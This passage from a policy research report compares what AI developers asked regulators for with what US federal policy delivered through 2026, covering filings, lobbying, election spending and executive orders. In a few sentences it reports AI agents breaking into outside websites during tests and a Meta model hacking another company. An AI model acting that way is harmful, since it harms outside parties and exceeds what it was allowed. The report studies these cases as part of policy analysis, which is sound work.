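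## Do developers ask for the same things outside their filings?

Developers mostly make the same main requests outside their filings, but they have changed what they will accept in return. OpenAI still wants federal law to override state rules on frontier AI, and Meta still defends open weights. But in June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published plans for federal oversight that went well beyond their 2025 filings on the AI Action Plan. Private lobbying is harder to compare with filings, because US disclosure reports show how much a company spent and on which subjects, but not what it asked for.

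### OpenAI's 2022 paper on the EU's AI Act

In June 2023, Billy Perrigo's TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* revealed an early gap between a developer's public and private positions. Perrigo had obtained a paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. The draft act placed strict duties, such as human oversight, on "high-risk" systems, and some of the proposed wording would have put general-purpose systems in that class. OpenAI objected, writing, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," though it conceded that people could put the language model to high-risk uses.

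In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called for a new US agency to govern powerful models. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* reports that he won praise for this proactive approach at a Senate hearing.

The contrast between OpenAI's two statements is weaker evidence of insincerity than it first appears. They came eight months apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. A company could also oppose the high-risk label for GPT-3 and want a regulator for much stronger models without contradicting itself. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had changed a great deal since then. Still, it had sought lighter duties in a paper that the public could not read, so its critics could not respond.

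The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI wanted this, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter rules, so the outcome doesn't show that OpenAI's paper was decisive.

### What did the five companies propose in 2026?

| Company | Testing | Power to block a release | Outside audits | Preemption of state law |
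|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Required, for four kinds of catastrophic risk | Yes, with several possible designs | Required, with published findings | Only by an equally strict federal law |
| OpenAI | Required before release, by a federal body | No | Required every year | Yes, for frontier safety |
| Google | Developer attests that it tested properly | No | Annual and confidential | Federal lead, but no explicit request |
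| Microsoft | Government-led, before release | Licensing, in a 2023 plan | Tied to licensing, in the 2023 plan | None reported |
| Meta | Opposes review before release; offers access during training | No | None mentioned | None reported |

In 2025, Anthropic said testing should become mandatory only if evidence of critical risks emerged first. Anthropic (2026) dropped that condition. Its framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. Penalties would grow with a company's global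 revenue.

Anthropic was less definite about blocking releases. It wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, and listed several possible designs. Under one, a government agency could stop a developer from releasing more models if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. An optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, so a model that worried the government's experts could still be released if neither the developer nor the evaluator found such a risk.

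Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been firmer. He wants an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

In both its 2025 filing and its 2026 framework, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test models for biological and cyber risks. The filing barely touched on loss of control, but the framework makes it a main category. Amodei had already emphasized that danger in a January 2026 essay, which began its account of the risks with AI "autonomy", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He still called transparency laws "the right place to start" in that essay. Five months later, Anthropic wrote that transparency alone was "not sufficient for advanced AI".

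**OpenAI.** In 2025 OpenAI wanted cooperation with federal testers to be voluntary. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it proposed making cooperation compulsory for the most capable models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, would examine a model before release and recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compare the five companies in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and write that OpenAI did not address whether CAISI should be able to halt releases. They based this on two other OpenAI documents, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* rules out that power.

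The blueprint also lets a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline, even if the reason is a lack of staff or hardware. This protects companies from government delays, but Congress could weaken the system by underfunding CAISI.

OpenAI's request for preemption, in which federal law overrides state rules, is the clearest match with its filing. When the company filed in 2025, its policy chief Chris Lehane told reporters that part of the incentive to cooperate should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025). He thought the state rules would be nowhere near as good as federal ones. A year later, OpenAI (2026) supported three state laws on frontier safety: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It still wanted federal law to override state rules on the same risks once a comprehensive federal system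 was in place.

OpenAI's position on liability did change. In 2025 it wanted liability protections for companies that cooperated, but the blueprint says the law "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility".

In a commentary on the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's plan needs tests, measurements and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Mandatory evaluations would wait until CAISI was ready, but preemption could take effect on the day a law passed. In that case, states would lose their power over frontier safety before the federal tests began.

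Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Its board would include industry representatives and independent directors. Before releasing a significantly new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and tested the model properly. Auditors would check every year whether the developer had kept to that framework, and would report confidentially, only after the developer had had a chance to fix any problems.

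A developer with a weak framework could pass such an audit by following that framework faithfully. Google accepts that this is a first step and suggests that audits of the models themselves could become mandatory once the FARO has developed standards. But in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, introduced the plan to the public as involving "voluntary audits", which makes it sound softer than the white paper does.

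Google's view of the danger in its 2026 paper matches its 2025 filing. The capabilities that would bring a model under the FARO are help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control is not among them. The two documents differ most clearly on preemption, which Google asked for in 2025. The 2026 paper says only that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security.

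**Microsoft.** In 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a new agency that would license powerful models before release. Accounts of Microsoft's 2025 filing mention no such request, which is the clearest difference between the filing and the company's public statements. Microsoft supported stricter rules for riskier systems both times, and Smith's licences would have applied only to a class of especially powerful models.

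Smith called for binding rules again in October 2026. *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) reports that he wanted global regulation with an "emergency brake" for developers, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns* adds that he wanted the law to require incident reports. According to *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith* (Mills, 2026), he also wanted government-led evaluation before release. Yet *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do* (Hersey, 2026) reports that in February he had said AI companies could act properly on issues like child safety and jobs without legislation. The subjects are different, so he did not directly reverse his position, but his reasoning in February would apply equally to incident reports.

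Meta has changed least. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published an essay calling the concentration of power AI's biggest risk. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Zuckerberg rejected review before release because delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He proposed instead that companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta was also releasing the weights of a new model and giving its own board the power to approve safety criteria for releases.

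The defence of open weights matches Meta's 2025 filing. No clear mismatch is on record, though the offer of early access goes beyond anything reported from that filing. With early access, officials could learn of a danger sooner than they would from a test just before release. But they would be examining an unfinished model, and the access would not give them power to act on what they learned.

The companies are less united than press accounts have made them sound. Constantin writes that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and one body to have the power to restrict access to dangerous ones. But OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI no power to restrict a release, and Google's paper has the developer vouch for its own testing.

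### Why did the positions change?

One explanation is that the companies saw new evidence of danger. OpenAI's blueprint reports "early signs" that AI is speeding up its own development, which its 2025 filing did not mention. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a later series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside websites during tests. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. If it did, the pause is better evidence of real concern than any policy paper, because pausing costs money.

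But danger alone can't explain the differences between companies' positions. Zuckerberg's essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Meta had as much reason to worry as its rivals, but it still opposed review before release.

Another explanation is commercial. The Associated Press points out that the leading labs and their investors stood to profit from expected stock market listings, and a reputation for caution might reassure buyers. An analysis from Shanghai's Fudan University similarly suggests that Anthropic needs to show investors that it leads in safety and to protect its position in a crowded market. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, following a proposal by Hassabis. Aidan Gomez, chief executive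 of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them.

The charge that safety rules protect large companies fits some of these proposals better than others. Anthropic's framework would exempt most small developers, so the direct costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Google's plan fits the charge better, since established companies would pay for the regulator and sit on its board. Commercial interest helps explain the details, because each company tends to avoid the rule that would hurt it most. Meta, for example, rejects delays that would hold up its open models, and Google's plan would keep audit reports confidential.

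Politics had also changed. In 2025 OpenAI was trying to prevent state frontier safety laws, but by mid-2026 three large states had passed them. A federal law with similar duties would therefore add less to OpenAI's obligations than it would have in 2025, and preemption would protect it from stricter state laws later. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was foundering, so Lehane had turned to the states for safety laws "that the industry can live with".

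*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) calls this strategy "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws built on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and Congress would then adopt them nationally. Lehane also warned states against "policy creep" and against making national security decisions. So the state laws would limit how far states go as well as provide the basis for federal law. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois.

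Politics probably explains OpenAI's new approach to the states better than fear or profit does. But it doesn't explain well why, in September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman supported him. President Trump had dismissed such warnings as a hoax, so companies that only wanted to please the White House would have kept quiet. The companies may have been thinking of voters and the midterm elections rather than the president, as the Associated Press suggests, or they may have been frightened.

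Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That is true, but its proposals changed a great deal between its 2025 filing and its 2026 framework.

### Lobbying, trade associations and election money

Lobbying by the newer AI companies has grown quickly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying, nearly three times as much as before, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, almost double. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. These figures come from *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, an article on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no that summarises Financial Times reporting on public disclosures. Meta then spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), more than Anthropic and OpenAI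 together had spent in six months.

These lobbying totals don't show whether a company supported or opposed safety rules. Anthropic outspent OpenAI while publicly asking for stricter rules, and both companies also lobby about other matters.

Trade associations make the comparison harder still. In January, BSA (2026), a software association to which Microsoft belongs, called for national AI legislation to provide "clarity, consistency, and direction". This fits Smith's own statement in July that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", reported in The Next Web's *the US is regulating AI with rules nobody can read* (2026). But an association can take a position that some members would not defend in their own names. For example, several associations urged NIST to keep its guidance on AI agents voluntary, and outsiders can't easily tell which members wanted that.

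Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. That is about thirty times what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in half a year. The recipients include super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and groups that don't name their donors. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

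The donors want different things, so it is misleading to treat their donations as one campaign. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to a political committee that promotes AI regulation, which is consistent with the company's published requests. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs "backed by OpenAI and a16z" (Andreessen Horowitz) that want to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

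This may not contradict OpenAI's support for three state safety laws, even though the two seem sharply inconsistent. A donation from an OpenAI executive is not necessarily a decision by OpenAI, and "backed by" does not specify whose money it was. OpenAI could also consistently support the three laws while opposing stricter or different ones elsewhere. The contradiction would be clear if OpenAI itself had paid for attacks on a lawmaker for sponsoring one of the laws it endorsed.

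### Research on influence beyond comments

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned the status that companies and their staff enjoy among officials. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

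Google's 2026 paper shows how agenda-setting might work. It proposes a special regulator for national security risks and mostly existing law for everyday uses of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that by drawing this line, Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly complained to the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the military use of AI today. A study of comments would miss this kind of influence because it starts from the question the government asked.

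The interview counts show how many experts thought of a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Seventeen people is also a small sample, and experts who read the same articles and attend the same meetings may repeat one another. The study is most useful as a list of what to investigate.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use safety technology to influence how they are regulated in two ways. Companies can use tools such as encryption and synthetic data to move their activities outside existing privacy law. They can also use model evaluations, alignment techniques and open releases to steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Google's plan partly fits the second pattern, since its first audits would measure a company against a safety framework that the company wrote.

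This analysis describes how such tools could weaken a rule but doesn't measure how often they have. A company that sincerely wanted safer models would probably behave the same way. Voluntary practice also sometimes leads to law. Leading developers had published safety frameworks before states began to require them, and OpenAI tested models voluntarily with CAISI before proposing that Congress make such tests compulsory. In both cases, the voluntary work may have made it easier to write a binding rule.

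*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 paper by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, makes a stronger charge in its title. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, evidence that the companies lobby hard through many channels would not be enough to prove capture. The charge is also harder to bring against the companies as a group because they disagree with each other. If Congress gave an agency the power to block releases, Anthropic would get what it asked for, while OpenAI and Meta would lose.

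## Have US federal AI policies followed what developers asked for?

Federal policy since 2025 has given AI developers much of what they asked for, but it is hard to show that their filings were the reason. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 matched their requests for faster data-center permits, wider government use of AI, support for open models and voluntary federal testing. But President Trump had already moved towards most of these policies, and many other organisations wanted them too. Developers usually got little when they asked for something the administration did not already favour. The clearest sign of their influence came outside the formal comment process. In May 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on frontier models, reportedly after calls from technology executives, and then signed a weaker one.

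### How the White House made the plan

Trump chose the plan's direction before anyone commented. On 20 January 2025 he revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, and three days later he told officials to write a plan for sustaining American dominance in AI. The National Science Foundation published its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025) on 6 February. Officials wrote in it that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate", and promised only to take comments "into consideration".

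Respondents had until 15 March to send up to 15 pages. The government published the replies, 10,068 by NITRD's count, on 24 April. White House science director Michael Kratsios said in the announcement (White House, 2025) that the volume reflected Americans' deep interest in AI, but he did not say what officials had learned from the replies. The plan followed on 23 July.

Each respondent also had to include a sentence allowing the government to reuse its submission "without attribution", so an official could copy a developer's wording into the plan without naming the developer.

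The plan has no force of law, IAPP notes. A request that made it into the plan therefore became a recommendation, which officials might or might not carry out. Alongside the plan, Trump issued three executive orders that do bind federal agencies. They covered ideological bias in the AI that the government buys, permits for data centers and exports of American AI.

### What became of each request?

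Federal policy matched developers' requests most closely on energy and government use. Anthropic wanted faster permits for data centers and power plants, and wanted to put power plants on federal property. In OpenAI's filing, Lehane suggested exempting AI infrastructure from some reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act. AGORA's online copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains new exemptions of this kind, faster permits and an offer of federal land, but not Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027.

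The White House even took up one of Lehane's minor themes, training electricians and heating and cooling technicians. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had criticised OpenAI's interest in such training as a distraction. "Arguably, they're deploying three main strategies in DC," he said in *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk he gave before the plan came out. The three were distraction, exaggerating the threat from China and undermining state laws.

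Anthropic had also proposed finding every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video, and adding AI to it. Under the plan, agencies would give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit, as far as practicable. But the plan would also place a new condition on sales, because the government would buy only from developers whose models were "objective" and free from "top-down ideological bias". According to IAPP, few organisations had made that a priority in their comments.

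**State laws.** OpenAI and Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Only Congress can do that, and IAPP judges that the White House went as far as it could without legislation. The White House proposed that federal agencies limit a state's AI funding if its AI rules might make the money less effective, and that the Federal Communications Commission check whether state laws interfered with its work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants federal safeguards on AI, opposed the funding limits as a "moratorium-style proposal". In December 2025 Trump went further and ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

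This only partly matches OpenAI's request. Lehane had wanted relief from state rules on frontier model security for companies that agreed to work with the federal government. The plan's funding limits could apply to any AI law that an agency considered a burden, and companies would not have to do anything in return. The White House also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws but did not define the term. The plan does not include the liability protection that OpenAI and Google requested.

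**Chips.** Developers disagreed about the diffusion rule, a January 2025 regulation that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips the middle tier could buy. Anthropic wanted it tighter. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic thought smugglers might exploit this. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one and end the country caps. Google objected to the rule, according to Meyer's (2025) comparison of the filings in Fortune. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which was closer to Google's position than to OpenAI's, and furthest from Anthropic's.

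Anthropic also asked for controls on the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for sales of the chip to China, but in July, shortly before the plan came out, it reversed that decision. Whether a study records this as a success for Anthropic therefore depends on when the study ends. Anthropic criticised the reversal on the day the plan was published and argued that controls on the H20 would be consistent with the plan's recommendations.

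The plan does call for stronger enforcement. Officials would explore ways to verify where chips are and work with intelligence agencies to catch smugglers. Commerce would also write new controls on components of chipmaking machines. Commenters other than developers had asked for much of this. IFP counted 194 recommendations on export controls in the docket, most of them for stronger or more effective controls. The recommendations included location features in chips and help from intelligence agencies. The plan does not include Anthropic's request for more enforcement money.

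OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted the Commerce Department to be able to test frontier models, and the plan gives this work to CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, "in partnership with frontier AI developers". IFP (2025) had also asked for a fast government testing capacity in its filing. The plan doesn't require developers to take part, so it is closer to what OpenAI and Google wanted than to Anthropic's conditional request for compulsory testing. It also leaves out the immediate compulsory testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that Brakel wanted.

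One passage on testing in the plan resembles OpenAI's filing quite closely. Lehane had proposed checking foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". The plan has CAISI look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, including "the possibility of backdoors". An official may have borrowed the wording from Lehane, but both phrases are common in writing about national security.

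**Open models.** Meta had urged the government not to restrict open models and to use them wherever possible, according to PYMNTS. The plan calls the decision whether to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer", a position Meta also took in 2024, The Decoder reported. The plan would have officials help small businesses adopt open models, but it does not tell agencies to prefer them. AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM founded, had also asked for support for open models, as had IFP and Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute. Anthropic's request for export limits on some model weights is not in the plan and is hard to reconcile with leaving release to the developer.

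Copyright was the main issue on which developers did not get what they asked for. OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted the government to support their view that training a model on copyrighted work is fair use, meaning that it needs no permission. Meta asked for an executive order. AI Progress (2025), a coalition that includes these three companies, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, filed a separate letter defending existing copyright law. The plan does not mention copyright, so the thousands of individuals who wanted protection for artists did not get it either. The omission probably hurt developers less, because they could keep training models while the courts decided.

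**Interpretability and control.** The plan comes closest to addressing alignment in a section on understanding and controlling AI systems. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a given output, and control research looks for ways to keep a system from causing harm even if it is misaligned. The White House wrote that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and told DARPA, the military's research agency, to start a program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack.

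Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had asked for this research program in its filing, though Anthropic praised it afterwards. Other commenters had, and IFP's count of the docket includes requests for interpretability research and for DARPA money to make models more robust and explainable. *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), from the think tank IAPS, had urged the White House to build trust in American AI and prepare to adapt as the technology changed. When the plan came out, an IAPS researcher called the program "great to see" but wanted it to cover neglected problems such as interactions between several AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI thought the research would help make frontier AI secure.

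The plan has few binding duties to reduce catastrophic risk. The clearest would require research institutions that receive federal money, not AI developers, to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this rather than take the institutions' word for it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had asked for this requirement.

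Brakel's list also included a shutdown mechanism for all models, a moratorium on AI that improves or copies itself, measures against superhuman manipulation, and incident reporting. The White House plan includes none of the first three. It directs agencies to plan how they will respond to incidents and to encourage people to share information about vulnerabilities, but it does not require developers to report anything. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the plan as "increasing oversight of AI systems while maintaining a hands-off approach" to firm rules.

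In the table, "absent" means the plan doesn't address the request, and "rejected" means the plan or another administration decision went against it.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power for data centers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, IFP and many others | Adopted, without Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target |
| Wider government use of AI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Adopted, with a new condition on ideological bias |
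| Voluntary government testing of frontier models | OpenAI, Google; Anthropic and IFP also wanted government testing | Adopted |
| Support for open models | Meta, AI Alliance, Stanford HAI, IFP | Adopted, without a preference in government purchasing |
| Research on interpretability and control | Various commenters, but not Anthropic or OpenAI | Adopted |
| Federal law overriding state rules on frontier models | OpenAI, Google | Partly adopted, through funding limits |
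| Stronger enforcement of chip controls | Anthropic, IFP | Partly adopted, without more money |
| Better data on AI and jobs | Anthropic, Future of Life Institute | Partly adopted, using existing surveys |
| AI incident reporting | Future of Life Institute | Partly adopted, with no duty to report |
| Controls on H20 chips | Anthropic | Rejected by the administration after a brief trial |
| Export limits on some model weights | Anthropic | Rejected in effect |
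| Government backing for fair use in training | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Absent |
| Protection from liability | OpenAI, Google | Absent |
| More disclosure by developers about testing and security | Anthropic | Absent |
| Compulsory testing for catastrophic risks | Future of Life Institute; Anthropic, on a condition | Absent |
| Shutdown mechanism, moratorium on self-improving AI | Future of Life Institute | Absent |

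Adding up the rows would not give a useful success rate, because each request counts equally. Faster permits for data centers could be worth billions of dollars to a developer, while better job statistics are worth very little.

### Published comparisons of the plan and the comments

IAPP compared the plan with the main themes in 755 comments from organisations and found that the plan met three common requests: training in AI skills, investment in data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and business. The plan went further than the comments on "woke AI", semiconductors, export controls and the military. It left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses, which were also common requests.

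IAPP's analysis is a useful overview of the docket, but it offers little information about developers in particular, because IAPP grouped companies with universities, charities and local governments and did not publish a score for each sender. Like Karakanta and colleagues in the study described earlier, IAPP also compared themes, which can't show whose requests succeeded.

Anthropic wrote in its own assessment that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its filing, which somewhat overstated the match. For example, it cited the plan's call for a new request for information on federal rules that hold back AI, but its filing had asked officials to find barriers to the use of AI inside federal agencies, a much narrower task. The White House issued the new request in September 2025, and NetChoice (2025), a trade association for internet companies, praised the plan's "light-touch national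 framework" in its reply.

### Did the filings cause the matches?

Federal policies on energy and government use probably did not result from developers' requests. Trump had ordered a plan to promote American dominance in AI before the government asked for comments, and the request listed data centers, energy and procurement among its subjects. IFP counted 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure, including exemptions from environmental review and the use of federal land. Officials would have read the same ideas in many other letters if OpenAI had not filed. Just Security compared submissions from companies, business groups and civil society, and also found that they converged on infrastructure and several other themes.

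Disagreements between developers are more informative, because the administration could not please everyone. It sided with Google against Anthropic on the diffusion rule, with Meta against Anthropic on open weights, and with OpenAI and Google against Anthropic on whether testing should ever become compulsory. Each time, it chose the position with fewer restrictions on American companies. The other companies may have lobbied better than Anthropic, but an administration that disliked restrictions would have made the same choices without any submissions from developers.

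The federal decision that developers most plausibly influenced was to keep the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI. The institute was created under Biden, and Trump might well have closed it, since he had revoked Biden's order on AI. All three leading developers wanted the Commerce Department to keep some testing role. Their support may have mattered, since CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates or is legally compelled to.

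Other commenters made this request too. IFP found that they named NIST, the agency that houses the institute, more often than any other office. Counting the institute itself, NIST appeared in about 8 percent of the recommendations that named any part of the government. Brakel's claim that almost everyone who replied agreed NIST would be a good home for oversight can't be right, because most of the replies were short letters about copyright. Without internal drafts or memos, it is impossible to tell whether the developers' letters changed the decision.

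The letters were also only one of several ways developers lobbied the government. Platformer points out that OpenAI and Meta used the rise of DeepSeek to justify policies they had been lobbying for before it became well known. If officials had already accepted those arguments in meetings, the companies were just repeating them publicly in their letters.

### The 2024 reporting rule

In September 2024, under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report quarterly on models they trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The reports would have covered safety test results and how developers protected model weights from theft. Unlike the Action Plan, the proposal was part of a notice-and-comment rulemaking.

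The Commerce Department had not issued the reporting rule when Trump took office and revoked the Biden order that called for it, so any developer that disliked the reporting duty got the result it wanted. The White House wrote in the Action Plan that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

Comments on the rule are very unlikely to have been the cause. The Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform, two months before Commerce published the proposal. Companies may have helped bring about that promise, but not by commenting on a rule that didn't yet exist. Most of the studies of rulemaking described earlier would leave this case out. A developer that supported the reports, or wanted to change the threshold, never got an answer.

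### The report on open model weights

The NTIA's 2024 consultation ended in a report, so readers can compare the comments with the conclusion. The NTIA's request for comment was already fairly sympathetic to open models. The agency warned that innovation could suffer if only a few organisations had access to the most capable models, and suggested that open models might be easier to adapt and to inspect for problems.

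In a reply of more than 45 pages, Meta opposed restrictions on releasing weights and argued that openness had promoted both innovation and safety since the early internet. The NTIA advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act on it, while continuing to encourage innovation. Meta therefore avoided restrictions, but the advice left open the option of imposing them later.

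Aaronson and Moreno studied this consultation and two in other countries, and argue that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI. The US outcome was close to what most commenters seemed to want, but further from the views of the wider public in the YouGov poll described earlier.

Meta asked for much the same thing in 2024 and 2025, but it got more the second time, when the White House's Action Plan dropped the NTIA's cautious approach to restrictions and told the agency to promote open models. Meta's request can't explain the difference, because it had hardly changed. The new president and the success of DeepSeek's open model are more likely explanations.

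### Federal decisions in 2026

In 2026 the administration began to pay more attention to the dangers of frontier models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Action Plan. Developers had asked for this voluntary testing a year earlier.

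Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony and told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Several prominent technology executives had reportedly pushed back against the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was reportedly among those who called Trump (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

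Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. It gives the government 30 days to review a model before release, down from 90, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Submitting a model is voluntary, and the order does not require developers to obtain a licence or other permission.

This is better evidence of influence than any match in the Action Plan, because the draft drew an objection and within two weeks was changed in the direction the objectors wanted. It isn't proof, since the account of the calls comes from press reports and Trump may have had his own doubts. The objectors also may not have spoken for the whole industry. In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for compulsory testing, which would have bound them more tightly than the order did.

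Officials then worked out the details largely in private. The order required the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities within 60 days and use them to decide which models the review should cover. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could therefore widen or narrow the review without telling or consulting the public. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was truly voluntary.

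In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system and reports that the government had still not published it by mid-October. If Conner is right, the executives who objected in May may have won less than the text of the order suggests. Outsiders can't compare the framework with what any developer or safety group requested until it is published.

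In October, the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that a federal task force under Jay Clayton was then shaping the government's relationship with developers. NIST invited public comment more formally when it asked about AI agents, but that docket has so far led to a summary of the replies and no binding rule.

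The government did issue a binding rule on chips on 15 November. It was an interim final rule, which an agency issues without first publishing a proposal, usually taking comments afterwards. The Commerce bureau in charge of export controls said the rule would stop foreign customers from avoiding restrictions by renting advanced chips in another country's data centers (BIS, 2026). The rule also requires licences for sales to five more countries, according to Johnson (2026).

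Some commenters on the Action Plan had proposed a similar rule 20 months earlier, which would have required cloud companies to verify who was renting large amounts of computing power. But *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The scandal explains the timing much better than the comments do, although officials may have taken the remedy from the comments.

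## What did developers' letters change in California's and New York's AI safety laws?

Anthropic very probably changed California's AI safety bill of 2024, and the evidence of influence is stronger there than for any of the federal policies. In July it sent legislators a detailed list of requests. In August they granted about half of the requests, and the bill's author said he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, after cuts that a legislative committee attributed to "opposition concerns" without saying who had requested which cuts. New York then scaled back its own bill to be close to California's law.

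### What did SB 1047 require?

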